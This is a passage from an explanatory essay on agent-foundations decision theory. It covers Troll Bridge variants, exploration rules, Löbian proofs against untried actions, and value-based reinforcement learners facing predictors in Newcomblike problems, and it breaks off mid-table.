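The simplest way to avoid the punishment is to give crossing a high starting estimate. An agent that starts with an estimate of 1 crosses because it expects to gain, so it is exploiting, and the troll has nothing to punish. If the bridge is bad, a few failures correct the estimate. The agent can therefore test the bridge without taking an action it considers second best.

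How much weight the agent should give its initial optimism depends on how reliable the bridge is. Suppose considered crossings succeed only 80% of the time. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.6 and never explores will abandon the bridge with probability 1/4, even though crossing pays 0.8 on average. If it instead starts at 1 and treats this estimate as ten past observations, it almost never abandons the bridge. But if every crossing fails, this agent crosses 11 times before its estimate drops below 0.5, and loses a total of 5.5 compared with staying.

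Optimism works only if the troll accepts the high estimate as the agent's real belief. A designer may set every starting estimate to 1 just to make the agent try everything, whatever the evidence suggests. A troll that can see this might count the resulting crossings as exploration, and the agent would then get 0 until it stopped crossing.

Appel discusses an algorithm that overestimates the actions it has neglected and retries them at a roughly logarithmic rate. A troll can defeat this algorithm if the agent starts by seriously underestimating the payoff of crossing the bridge and the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of the exploration rule.

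### Adding a bonus

The UCB1 algorithm has no random step, but a predictor can still tell from its uncertainty bonus when it is exploring. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses when it has no average payoff for crossing yet, or when staying has the higher average so far. UCB1's first crossing then gets a payoff of 0, so crossing has an average of 0 and staying has an average of 0.5. After that, UCB1 crosses only when the bonus makes up the difference, and the troll blows up the bridge each time.

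UCB1 would make about 36 crossings in 1,000 rounds and about 108 in a million. Over 1,000 rounds, it earns only 18 less than an agent that always stays, so it appears to have learned with little loss that the bridge is bad. But it earns 518 less than an agent that crosses by choice every time. The logarithmic guarantee limits only the first loss, because it depends on the assumption that the agent's trials show the payoff of crossing.

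The whole outcome depends on the initial crossing. If the troll didn't count it as exploration, the agent would receive a payoff of 1. Crossing would then have the higher average payoff, and the agent would cross safely in nearly every later round.

Some rules instead score each action by its estimated payoff plus the value of what the agent might learn from it. Appel suggests that a troll could blow up the bridge if the information from crossing is worth more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, staying pays 0.5, and the agent estimates the payoff of crossing at 0.4 and values the information at 0.2. Crossing scores 0.6, so the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0. If its estimate then falls to 0.2 and the value of further information to 0.15, crossing scores only 0.35 and the agent stops crossing. Once the information is worth less than 0.05,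 the troll would let the agent cross, but the agent would then cross only if its estimate were above 0.45, and the failed trial has made it much lower.

This troll can also stop an agent that starts at 0.6. If the agent values the information from crossing at 0.1, the troll blows up the bridge, even though the agent would cross without counting that information. An agent can cross safely only if it is already fairly sure of what it will find.

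### Can the troll target Thompson sampling?

An agent using Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best (Hartford 2019, *Thompson Sampling*). The method has no separate exploration step, but as Appel conceded, the troll could still punish the agent for crossing when it doesn't rank crossing first.

Suppose the agent believes that crossing always pays 1 with probability 0.4 and always pays 0 with probability 0.6. Its expected payoff from crossing is 0.4, so it ranks staying above crossing, but it crosses with probability 0.4 in each round.

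If the troll can punish only a separate exploration step, the troll never acts. The agent first crosses after 2.5 rounds on average, gets 1 and crosses from then on. If the troll punishes crossings that the agent ranks second, the first crossing pays 0. The agent concludes that crossing always pays 0 and never tries again. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.6, it would have ranked crossing first, and its first crossing would have paid 1.

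A troll could instead punish every crossing that depended on a random draw, but it would then also punish an agent that was 99% sure crossing was best. Such a troll punishes any uncertainty, which is a much stronger condition than punishing exploration.

Appel expects that people could fail in the same way. If the troll blew up the bridge whenever someone thought about doing something unusual just to see what would happen, a person who didn't know this might learn never to cross.

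### Keeping a record of the reasons

The averaging agent mixes two kinds of crossing, so it might do better to keep separate averages for exploratory and considered crossings. After 1,000 rounds, the two agents' records would look roughly like this:

| | Exploratory crossings | Considered crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that starts at 0.4 | 50, all paying 0 | none |
| Agent that starts at 0.6 | 50, all paying 0 | 900, all paying 1 |

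The agent that starts at 0.6 can now see that its reasons matter, so it can stop exploring at the bridge and raise its average payoff from 0.925 to 1. It also no longer risks giving up after an unlucky start, because a failed trial doesn't lower its estimate for considered crossings. A commenter on Appel's post thinks it somewhat plausible that an agent could generally rely on exploration but decide, for good reasons, not to explore in cases like this.

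The agent that starts at 0.4 benefits much less. Its record shows that all its evidence comes from exploratory crossings, so it has no reason to lower its estimate for considered ones. That estimate stays at 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the agent still prefers to stay. It can save 0.025 a round by giving up exploration, but it can't fill the empty cell in the table, because it would have to cross expecting to gain, and it doesn't expect to.

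Knowing that there might be a troll doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent is sure that the bridge either always collapses or has a troll that punishes exploration, and it gives the troll a probability of *q*. Crossing by choice is then worth *q*, so the agent does it if *q* is above 0.5.

1. At *q* = 0.55, the agent crosses by choice. If there is a troll, the crossing pays 1, and the agent knows that the troll exists.
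2. At *q* = 0.45, the agent prefers to stay, so crossing would be an experiment. An experiment pays 0 whether or not there is a troll.
3. The experiment would therefore leave *q* at 0.45. The agent can work this out in advance and has no reason to try it.

This agent reasons correctly and fully understands the troll's rule, but it still can't find out whether the troll exists. In the ordinary bandit problem, an agent that values the future enough has a reason to take a short-term loss to learn, but here, taking the loss for that reason destroys the information.

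An agent could also try to predict the payoff of a considered crossing from its general knowledge, without making one. Appel notes that such predictions tend to be worse for improbable events. To get the expected payoff given a considered crossing, the agent divides the probability-weighted sum of the payoffs from such crossings by the probability of making one. If that probability is 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the sum changes the estimate by 0.5, the whole difference in payoff between staying and crossing successfully.

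### A troll that demands past success

One might object that an agent doesn't deserve to cross just because it happened to start with a high estimate. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski considers a harsher version in which the troll lets the agent cross only if its past successful crossings justify its confidence.

No agent can build up that history. The first crossing fails because there are no earlier successes, and every later crossing fails for the same reason. An agent that starts at 0.6 crosses once, gets 0, and lowers its estimate to 0.3. An agent that is certain of success and refuses to learn gets 0 in every round. The best possible result is 0.5 a round, which an agent gets by staying.

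Low estimates for crossing are therefore correct in this version. Under the troll's rule, an agent with the right history would succeed, but no agent will ever have that history, so any crossing an agent could attempt would get 0. Demski compares avoiding the bridge to keeping one's hand out of a fire after getting burned every time, and sees nothing wrong with how a reinforcement learner reacts.

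In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses two tests to decide whether a bridge problem reveals a deep flaw in how an agent reasons. The first is whether the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and the second is whether it still seems that the agent could cross safely. The original repeated problem fails the first test, because an agent with a high starting estimate crosses. The harsher version passes the first test but fails the second, because crossing never works.

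### Is the problem fair?

Appel argues that the troll's bridge is an unfair test. Randomized experiments are one of the main ways to learn what causes what, and the troll disables them by making an action's result depend on whether the action is an experiment. If an agent needs a certain assumption to do well in some kind of environment, Appel sees no reason to demand that it do well where the assumption fails. Since someone can design a troll to defeat almost any exploration rule, failing at the bridge doesn't show that one rule is worse than another.

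Demski largely agrees about learners that don't reason logically. In the 2021 post, he calls the problem unfair to them, though he accepts that it illustrates a real weakness of exploration in environments that can detect exploration. He thinks an agent may reasonably refuse to cross because of its initial beliefs, but he is more troubled by agents that refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

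A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration a hack, but the complaint is about one-off choices. An agent that repeatedly meets the troll's bridge explores in order to use what it learns. The complaint therefore doesn't show that the troll punishes only something the agent could do without, and it doesn't settle whether the repeated version is fair.

Crossing is easy, which is the best argument against calling the problem unfair. An agent that starts at 0.6 and never explores gets 1 per round, more than twice as much as the exploring agent that starts at 0.4. It doesn't need to know about the troll or keep crossing regardless of the results, since it would stop after one failure.

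That agent's success could be specific to this bridge, so the table compares long-run average payoffs on five bridges for agents that start at 0.4 or 0.6 and either explore 10% of the time or not at all. Each of the four agents keeps a single average for crossing.

| Bridge | Starts at 0.4, explores | Starts at 0.4, never explores | Starts at 0.6, explores | Starts at 0.6, never explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
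| Always safe | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 1 |
| Always collapses | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Troll punishes exploration | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.925 (if not unlucky early on) | 1 |
| Troll demands past success | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Troll allows only exploration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exploration helps in only one of these cases, when the bridge is always safe and the agent starts with too low an estimate. There it nearly doubles the agent's payoff. In the other cases it changes nothing or lowers the payoff by up to 0.075 a round. The agent that starts at 0.6 and never explores does at least as well as the others on every bridge, partly because the payoffs never vary. If a good bridge sometimes failed, this agent could abandon it after one unlucky result.

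The last row reverses the troll's rule, so that crossing gives a reward of 1 on an exploration step and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts by staying soon crosses successfully while exploring, then chooses to cross, fails, and goes back to staying. Over time, the failures offset the successes, and its estimate for crossing hovers around 0.5. Separate averages for chosen and exploratory crossings would help here, because the agent makes both kinds. It would learn to stay except when exploring, and would get 0.525 a round.

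Demski's 2021 post describes a similar case that Eisenstat proposed, based on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the large one. An agent suspects that the predictor fills the large box only when the agent takes that box alone as an experiment. Each time it experiments this way, it finds $10. But it never takes the large box alone for the money, because it expects that to fail, so it can't learn from its successful trials whether the suspicion is right. Demski says that learning is clearly impossible in such a situation. An ordinary agent would conclude from the same successes that it should take only the large box. If the suspicion is correct, the ordinary agent is wrong. If it is false, the suspicious agent takes both boxes and gets $1 a round when it could have had $10.

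So Appel is right that no way of experimenting can be reliable against every predictor that responds to experiments. The same trial may be misleadingly bad on one bridge and misleadingly good on another, and an agent that has made only trials can't tell which bridge it is on. Still, the agent that starts at 0.4 could have avoided losing half of what was available at the first bridge. It needed only a more optimistic starting estimate, and it would have lost little by this if the bridge had turned out to be bad. A designer who expects trolls that respond to experiments to be common therefore has good reason to make the agent optimistic and let it explore less, though more exploration makes sense if the designer expects ordinary bridges.

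## Can an agent prove that an untried action must fail?

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem in which an agent must decide whether to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Here, crossing safely is worth +10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. An averaging learner with a high enough starting estimate crosses and keeps crossing. An agent that reasons logically can end up refusing to cross, whatever it believed at the start, because it finds a proof that crossing would destroy the bridge.

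### The proof

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A system is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction, and an inconsistent system proves every statement. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes, crossing would give the agent +10. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe.

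The agent searches for proofs of statements like "if I cross, I get 10" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It looks first for a proof that crossing gives 10, then that staying gives 10, then that crossing gives 0, and finally that staying gives 0.

Write C for "the agent crosses", U for its payoff, □ for "PA proves that" and ⊥ for a contradiction. The agent can reason as follows:

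1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10: □(C → U = −10).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses: C.
3. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0: □(C → U = 10) or □(C → U = 0).
4. The payoff can't be −10 and also 10 or 0, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross: □¬C.
5. PA therefore also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because an "if" statement with a false first part is true. But the agent's code makes it cross whenever that statement has a proof, and PA can verify this. So PA also proves that the agent crosses: □C.
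6. PA has now proved a contradiction, □⊥, so the troll blows up the bridge: U = −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. They relied on the supposition in step 1, so what PA has established is □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).
8. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof of C → U = −10, with no suppositions left.

The agent finds this proof and an easy proof that staying yields 0, so it stays. Unless PA is inconsistent, it will never find a proof that crossing yields more.

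Demski's post makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general, but the order above avoids the problem.

Another critic objects that the same method would prove that crossing implies 1 = 2, but step 6 would fail in that proof. If PA is inconsistent, it proves that 1 = 2, but PA can't derive 1 = 2 from the assumption that PA is inconsistent. PA can derive a payoff of −10 from that assumption and the assumption that the agent crosses, because the troll's rule makes the payoff −10 whenever both are true.

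Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing to cross, not to the refusal itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross a bridge that it can't prove safe. The agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### An agent that can take risks

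An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, since it doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. Demski's second agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes, and so probability 1 to anything PA proves. Its version of the chicken rule is that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

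The agent can't be certain that the chicken rule will never make it cross, because it can't be certain that its own logic is consistent. Suppose it gives this a probability of *q*. One might expect it to value crossing at

$$10(1-q) - 10q = 10 - 20q$$

and to cross if *q* is below one half. But there is another Löbian proof:

1. Suppose □(C → U = −10).
2. Suppose C.
3. By the first supposition, crossing has an expected payoff of −10 if it has one at all, and staying has 0. So the agent can't have crossed for the higher payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
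4. Therefore □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10), and by Löb's theorem PA proves C → U = −10.

The agent is now certain that crossing pays −10, however small *q* is. Suppose *q* is 0.001. The agent now expects to cross only if the chicken rule makes it cross, so it gives crossing a probability of 0.001 as well, and

$$P(\text{bridge blows up} \mid C) = \frac{P(C \text{ and bridge blows up})}{P(C)} = \frac{0.001}{0.001} = 1$$

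The answer would still be 1 if *q* were one in a million. The agent can be almost sure that its logic is sound and also certain that, if the agent crosses, its logic is unsound.

The size of the loss doesn't matter either, because step 3 requires only that being blown up is worse than staying. Suppose the payoff is −0.000001 for being blown up and 10 for crossing safely. An agent that weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross unless *q* was above 99.99999%. Demski's agent stays, because it compares a certain −0.000001 with a certain 0.

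The proof assumes that the agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs at once. Demski argues that this assumption isn't essential, as long as the agent accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem applies to PA as a whole, not to a search that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski replied that Andrew Critch has proved a version for limited searches, which requires further assumptions.

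### The Smoking Lesion

Demski compares the agent's reasoning to the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory. In it, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them want to smoke. Smoking is therefore evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend against it. But a person who refuses to smoke gives up the pleasure without lowering her chance of cancer.

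| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Action it leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it leads to | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
| What the agent does | Doesn't smoke | Doesn't cross |

Both agents evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and working out what follows, as if they had observed themselves taking it. Demski isn't satisfied with how philosophers usually set up the Smoking Lesion problem and now considers Troll Bridge the real version. Troll Bridge is more troubling because the agent's own reasoning makes crossing a bad sign, whereas nothing the smoker thinks affects how common the lesion is among smokers. Crossing is a sign of faulty logic only because the agent otherwise refuses to cross, and it refuses because of the proof. If it ignored the proof, it would cross for a good reason and the bridge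 would hold.

### Why experience doesn't help

An agent that sometimes crosses at random could learn that the bridge is safe. Demski regards exploration as a relative of the chicken rule, since both keep an agent from ruling out any action completely. But an agent that crosses at random is also crossing for a reason other than that it seems a good idea, so in the third version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses on an exploration step.

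The proof changes only slightly. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing in a particular round pays −10, but it crosses anyway. It knew that staying was better, so either it was exploring or the chicken rule made it cross. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

An agent that relies on a logical inductor takes time to find proofs, so it may cross safely for a long time before it finds the relevant one. During that time, with epsilon at 0.1 and exploratory choices split equally between the two actions, it averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 8.5 a round. Once it finds the proof, it crosses only when it explores, and its average falls to −0.5.

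This can happen even after a thousand safe crossings. They are strong evidence that the next crossing will be safe, but the agent gives more weight to a proof about the next round than to any pattern in earlier rounds. A mathematician who had checked a conjecture for the first thousand numbers would likewise abandon it if someone proved that it failed for the next one. The proof is also consistent with the agent's record, since the agent made all its earlier crossings because crossing looked best. Once crossing no longer looks best, the agent crosses only on exploration steps, and every crossing it then observes ends in an explosion.

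A high starting estimate kept the averaging learner crossing, but it only delays this agent's refusal to cross. The agent eventually stays even if it started out almost certain that its logic was consistent.

The claim about logical inductors is less secure than the other two. Demski omits the proof because it is more complicated. An earlier sketch appears in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, where he says he hasn't checked it in detail. According to the sketch, choosing a policy at an early stage of the market doesn't help, because however slowly the early stage grows, it eventually runs long enough to find the proof that the action must fail.

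### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

One commenter thinks the reasoning sounds sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing was a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Demski accepts the paraphrase but compares the reasoning to a mistake in chess. Suppose a player can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so she decides against the sacrifice. But she should work out where a move leads before deciding whether only a poor player would make it.

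The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day is right to treat a few dumb moves as a warning about her next ones. Demski conceded this but still objects when a move looks poor only because the player expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks poor.

The agent that acts only on proofs has an independent reason to distrust crossing, because it can't know that the bridge is safe, and Demski says that he could come to see its reasoning as sane. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Its only basis for thinking that it would be crossing for a bad reason is the proof itself.

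Another commenter argues that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, so it should consider only what crossing would cause and not use the observer's inference, even though that inference is a correct prediction. Demski agrees, and says that this is the problem he is pointing at.

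### Ways to block the proof

One suggestion is that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the proof. But it has to think for long enough to form sensible beliefs, and the proof is short enough that the agent may find it before then. Choosing a policy early has a similar timing problem. The agent could instead erase the proof from its memory, but it would then need some way to avoid finding it again, and whatever it kept for that purpose might reveal what it had erased.

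Dropping the chicken rule would remove one of the bad reasons for crossing, and so remove a step of the probabilistic proof. But without the rule, an agent can again prove that the $10 note is worthless and take the $5. Demski considers this worse, because such spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. He calls it a catch-22 because the agent needs the chicken rule to block one set of Löbian proofs, but the rule makes another set possible.

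A third option is to make the agent's beliefs follow logic less strictly. *passing troll bridge* (2018), by Appel, shows how this might work for an agent that relies on a market. In the standard logical inductor, a trader can buy any number of shares in a statement that has a proof, because it can't lose money on them. If a proof appeared that crossing is bad, even a small trader could bet enough on that statement to force its price up. The proof would then determine what the agent does, which is what the Löbian argument requires.

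(The same loophole affects the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem. If a proof appears that the 10 pays 10, a small trader can outbid the wealthy one, and the agent takes the 10. Appel therefore rejects an earlier argument that different logical inductors can settle on different notes, but suspects that the order in which proofs appear could still push an inductor towards either.)

Appel's remedy is to limit how many shares a trader can buy in one round according to its wealth, so that a rich trader can keep the agent crossing even if a proof appears. A safe crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. The rich trader, called the enforcer, buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, which keeps crossing slightly more attractive than staying. With epsilon at 0.1, about 95% of crossings succeed, so the shares the enforcer buys for at most 51 cents are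 worth about 95 cents on average. The enforcer gets richer, and traders who bet against it get poorer. The enforcer is like the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem, but it helps the agent, and its bets settle because the agent actually crosses.

The result depends on two assumptions that Appel didn't prove. The first is that news of safe crossings reaches the market at least as fast as news of explosions. The second is that if the enforcer starts with enough money, its opponents are very unlikely ever to catch up with it. Appel is extremely confident of the second because the opponents lose on average. The modified market also isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it by betting rapidly growing sums on statements that already have proofs. Appel says that it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper, but calls the construction "horribly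 hacky" and expects the true solution not to use exploration steps.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski raises a more general objection to loosening the logic. If a market is slow to accept proofs, traders can make a guaranteed profit by correcting it, so by the usual standards for good beliefs the market should become stricter. But a stricter market makes the agent stop crossing. Demski knows of no principle about beliefs that would justify being lax only in this case.

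Demski prefers to let the agent accept every proof but separate two numbers that evidential decision theory treats as one. The first is the payoff the agent expects on learning that it has crossed. The second is its estimate of what crossing would pay, which it uses to choose. Suppose past crossings have taught it that the second number is +10. The Löbian argument then breaks down:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10. The first number falls to −10, but the second stays at +10.
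2. The agent therefore crosses, and does so because crossing looks best to it.
3. That isn't a dumb reason, so the troll does nothing and the agent gets +10.
4. A proof that crossing is bad no longer implies that crossing is bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof never appears.

Since the proof doesn't exist, the two numbers never actually differ. Demski needs them to be equal in practice because he argues that an agent whose two numbers differ will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But the agent must be able to let them differ in a hypothetical case.

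A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two numbers differed. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that didn't choose as evidential decision theory does, and that evidential agents don't cross either. Since no agent could succeed, refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

It is harder to say where the second number comes from. A critic of the proposal points out that an agent can't hold a fixed belief that crossing yields +10, because it must be able to change its mind if the bridge really is bad. Demski suggests basing the number on bets that settle only if the agent crosses. A trader who bet against crossing because of a proof would then make money only if a crossing actually went badly. Demski admits that he hasn't worked out a theory in which the two numbers reliably agree.

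### Is the problem too hard?

Demski also considers accepting that agents will always be vulnerable to proofs like this one. He doesn't expect real trolls to be a common danger, and uses the problem mainly to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently. Failing the test matters only if the agent's reason for crossing was bad, and Demski thinks supporters of each theory should be able to agree that it was. Some supporters of the agent that acts only on proofs disagree. They call the problem unfair because they think it makes sense for the agent to treat its choice as settling whether PA is consistent.

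That defence is much less convincing for the probabilistic agent. The agent has a complete and correct description of the bridge, may be almost certain that its logic is sound, and would get 10 if it crossed because crossing looked best. Unlike with the troll that demanded past successes, success is also possible here, because an optimistic agent that neither reasons logically nor explores can cross safely.

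## Where can a reinforcement learner settle if its environment predicts it?

An agent that only averages its payoffs never searches for proofs about itself, so the Löbian argument doesn't affect it. But a predictor in its environment can still limit which policies the agent can settle on, however much experience the agent has.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a company that tests careful and aggressive driving in an autonomous car by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same way. The careful days presumably have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the company makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers know this, they start cutting in front of the cars. Journeys then take much longer than they did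 in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

### Estimating the value of each action

In value-based reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the total discounted payoff that follows each action in each state. One common method, Q-learning, updates the estimate *Q* after every action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

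Here the agent took action *a* in state *s*, received the payoff *r* and arrived in state *s*′. The learning rate η determines how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. If there is only one state and only the immediate payoff counts, a learning rate of 1/*n* gives the running average from the bandit problem.

The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. It can use epsilon-exploration or "softmax", which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where τ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the agent greedier. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 9, a softmax agent picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% of the time at 0.1.

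### Payoffs that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the payoff and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, which differs only in that both can also depend on the agent's policy, π. It has finite sets of states and actions, a discount factor, and two random functions, *T*(*s*, *a*, π) for the next state and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, π) for the payoff, which must stay within fixed limits.

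Newcomb's problem becomes such a process with a single state. Suppose the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* and forecasts one-boxing with the same probability, but it can't foresee the agent's random draw. One-boxing then pays 10*p* on average and two-boxing pays 10*p* + 1. The policy as a whole earns

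$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+1) = 1 + 9p$$

Taking both boxes yields 1 more than taking one, whatever the agent's policy. Yet an agent that always takes one box earns 10 a round, while an agent that always takes both earns 1.

A policy is ratifiable, as before, if all its actions are best when the predictor expects that policy. Formally, if *q*_π(*a* | *s*) is the expected payoff of taking action *a* in state *s* and otherwise following π, then in every state,

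$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a \mid s) = \max_{a'} q_\pi(a' \mid s)$$

In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Other problems have several ratifiable policies, and their payoffs can differ greatly. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, and the other player draws its action from the same policy as the agent. Always choosing A, always choosing B and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, and their expected payoffs are 2, 1 and 2/3, respectively.

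### Why the learner can't keep one-boxing

Bell and colleagues' theorem, that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, applies to the states that the learner visits infinitely often. It has two conditions:

- The learner becomes greedy in the limit, so the probability that it takes an action with a clearly lower estimate tends to zero.
- Its estimates become accurate in the limit. If its policy converges, they converge to the true payoffs under that policy, including the payoffs of actions it has almost stopped taking.

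The learner can't settle on one-boxing. It would get about 10 from one-boxing and about 11 from its rare trials of two-boxing, so it would switch. Unforeseen trials led Garrabrant's agent to take the 10 for the same reason. Q-learning and two related methods meet the second condition if they explore infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment whose response changes continuously with the policy.

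A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies, because it needs accurate estimates only for the actions it keeps taking. Bell and colleagues show that the limit policy then has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it actually uses pay the same. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. An agent that initially values one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 8, and never explores, will take one box forever and earn 10 a round. It underestimates two-boxing, which would pay 11 if it tried it once, but if it corrected the mistake, it would end up earning 1 a round.

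### Learners that never settle

If the environment's response changes continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists. Bell and colleagues think many real environments meet this condition. For example, a predictor often can't read exact probabilities from a program's code, but it can estimate them by running the program many times, and these estimates vary continuously with the policy. The learner may still be unable to reach a ratifiable policy.

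In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy.

An agent that explores in 10% of rounds never follows this policy, because it always goes to the city it currently favours with probability 0.95. Death goes there with the same probability, so that city yields 0.5 on average and the other yields 9.5. The agent eventually comes to favour the other city, the average payoffs swap, and the cycle repeats. In the long run the agent divides its time about equally between the cities, as the best policy would. But Death knows which city the agent favours in each round, so the agent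 averages only 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.95 a round. As epsilon shrinks, this average falls towards zero.

A softmax agent can learn to mix its choices. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times in three, which earns 6.67 on average. They ran each simulation for 5,000 rounds, lowering the temperature in round *n* as *n* to the power −*k*. They counted a run as a success if the agent ended up valuing Aleppo at 5.5 or more, since an agent that always went there would value it at about 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for most values of *k* and 510,000 for each value tested between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent found the best policy reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the curve of success rates bent sharply at *k* = 0.5.

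Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions, arranged in a circle, that drives a softmax agent away from the only ratifiable policy. If the agent takes action *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, that action pays on average

$$\pi_{i+1} + 8788\,\pi_i\left(\pi_1-\tfrac14\right)\left(\pi_2-\tfrac14\right)\left(\pi_3-\tfrac14\right)$$

where action 3 is followed by action 1, and the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4.

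1. If the agent takes each action a third of the time, all three pay 2.03. This policy is ratifiable.
2. Suppose chance raises the probability of action 1 to 0.34 and lowers the others to 0.33. The actions now pay 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. Action 1 looks best, so the agent takes it more often and moves further from equal probabilities.
3. Once some probability falls below 1/4, the second term disappears and each action pays only the probability of the next one. An agent that mostly takes action 1 finds that action 3 pays the most. When it switches to action 3, action 2 pays the most, and after that action 1 does again.

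In the third stage, the agent earns less than 1/3 per round, compared with 2.03 at equal probabilities. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges in this problem if the agent explores infinitely often, updates all its estimates at the same learning rate and lowers its temperature to zero.

A learner may do better by not converging. In another game from Bell and colleagues, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies its probabilities. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Choosing each move a third of the time is the only ratifiable policy, but it earns −3 a round on average, the worst result of any policy. Always playing rock draws every round and earns 0, but it isn't ratifiable because paper would beat the copied rock. In five simulated runs with epsilon at 0.01, the agent kept switching its favourite move at longer and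 longer intervals. While it plays one move 99% of the time, it loses only about 0.09 a round. Bell and colleagues believe that the agent never settles, but they couldn't prove it.

Even if the policy keeps changing, the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action may converge. For one-state problems and learners that become greedy, Bell and colleagues prove that if several actions keep a share above zero in the limit, always taking one of them must yield the same payoff as always taking any other. Always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 1, so a learner can't settle into a fixed split between them.

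### Predicting the action or the policy

The learner's trouble with Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose the predictor can foresee each random draw, so that with probability *a* its forecast matches the action the agent takes. One-boxing then pays 10*a* on average, and two-boxing pays 11(1 − *a*) + *a* = 11 − 10*a*. When *a* is 0.9, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 2. The table compares this predictor with one that knows only the policy.

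| What the predictor knows | Agent's usual choice | Average payoff from one box | Average payoff from both | What a value-based learner settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action, with 90% accuracy | Either | 9 | 2 | One box |
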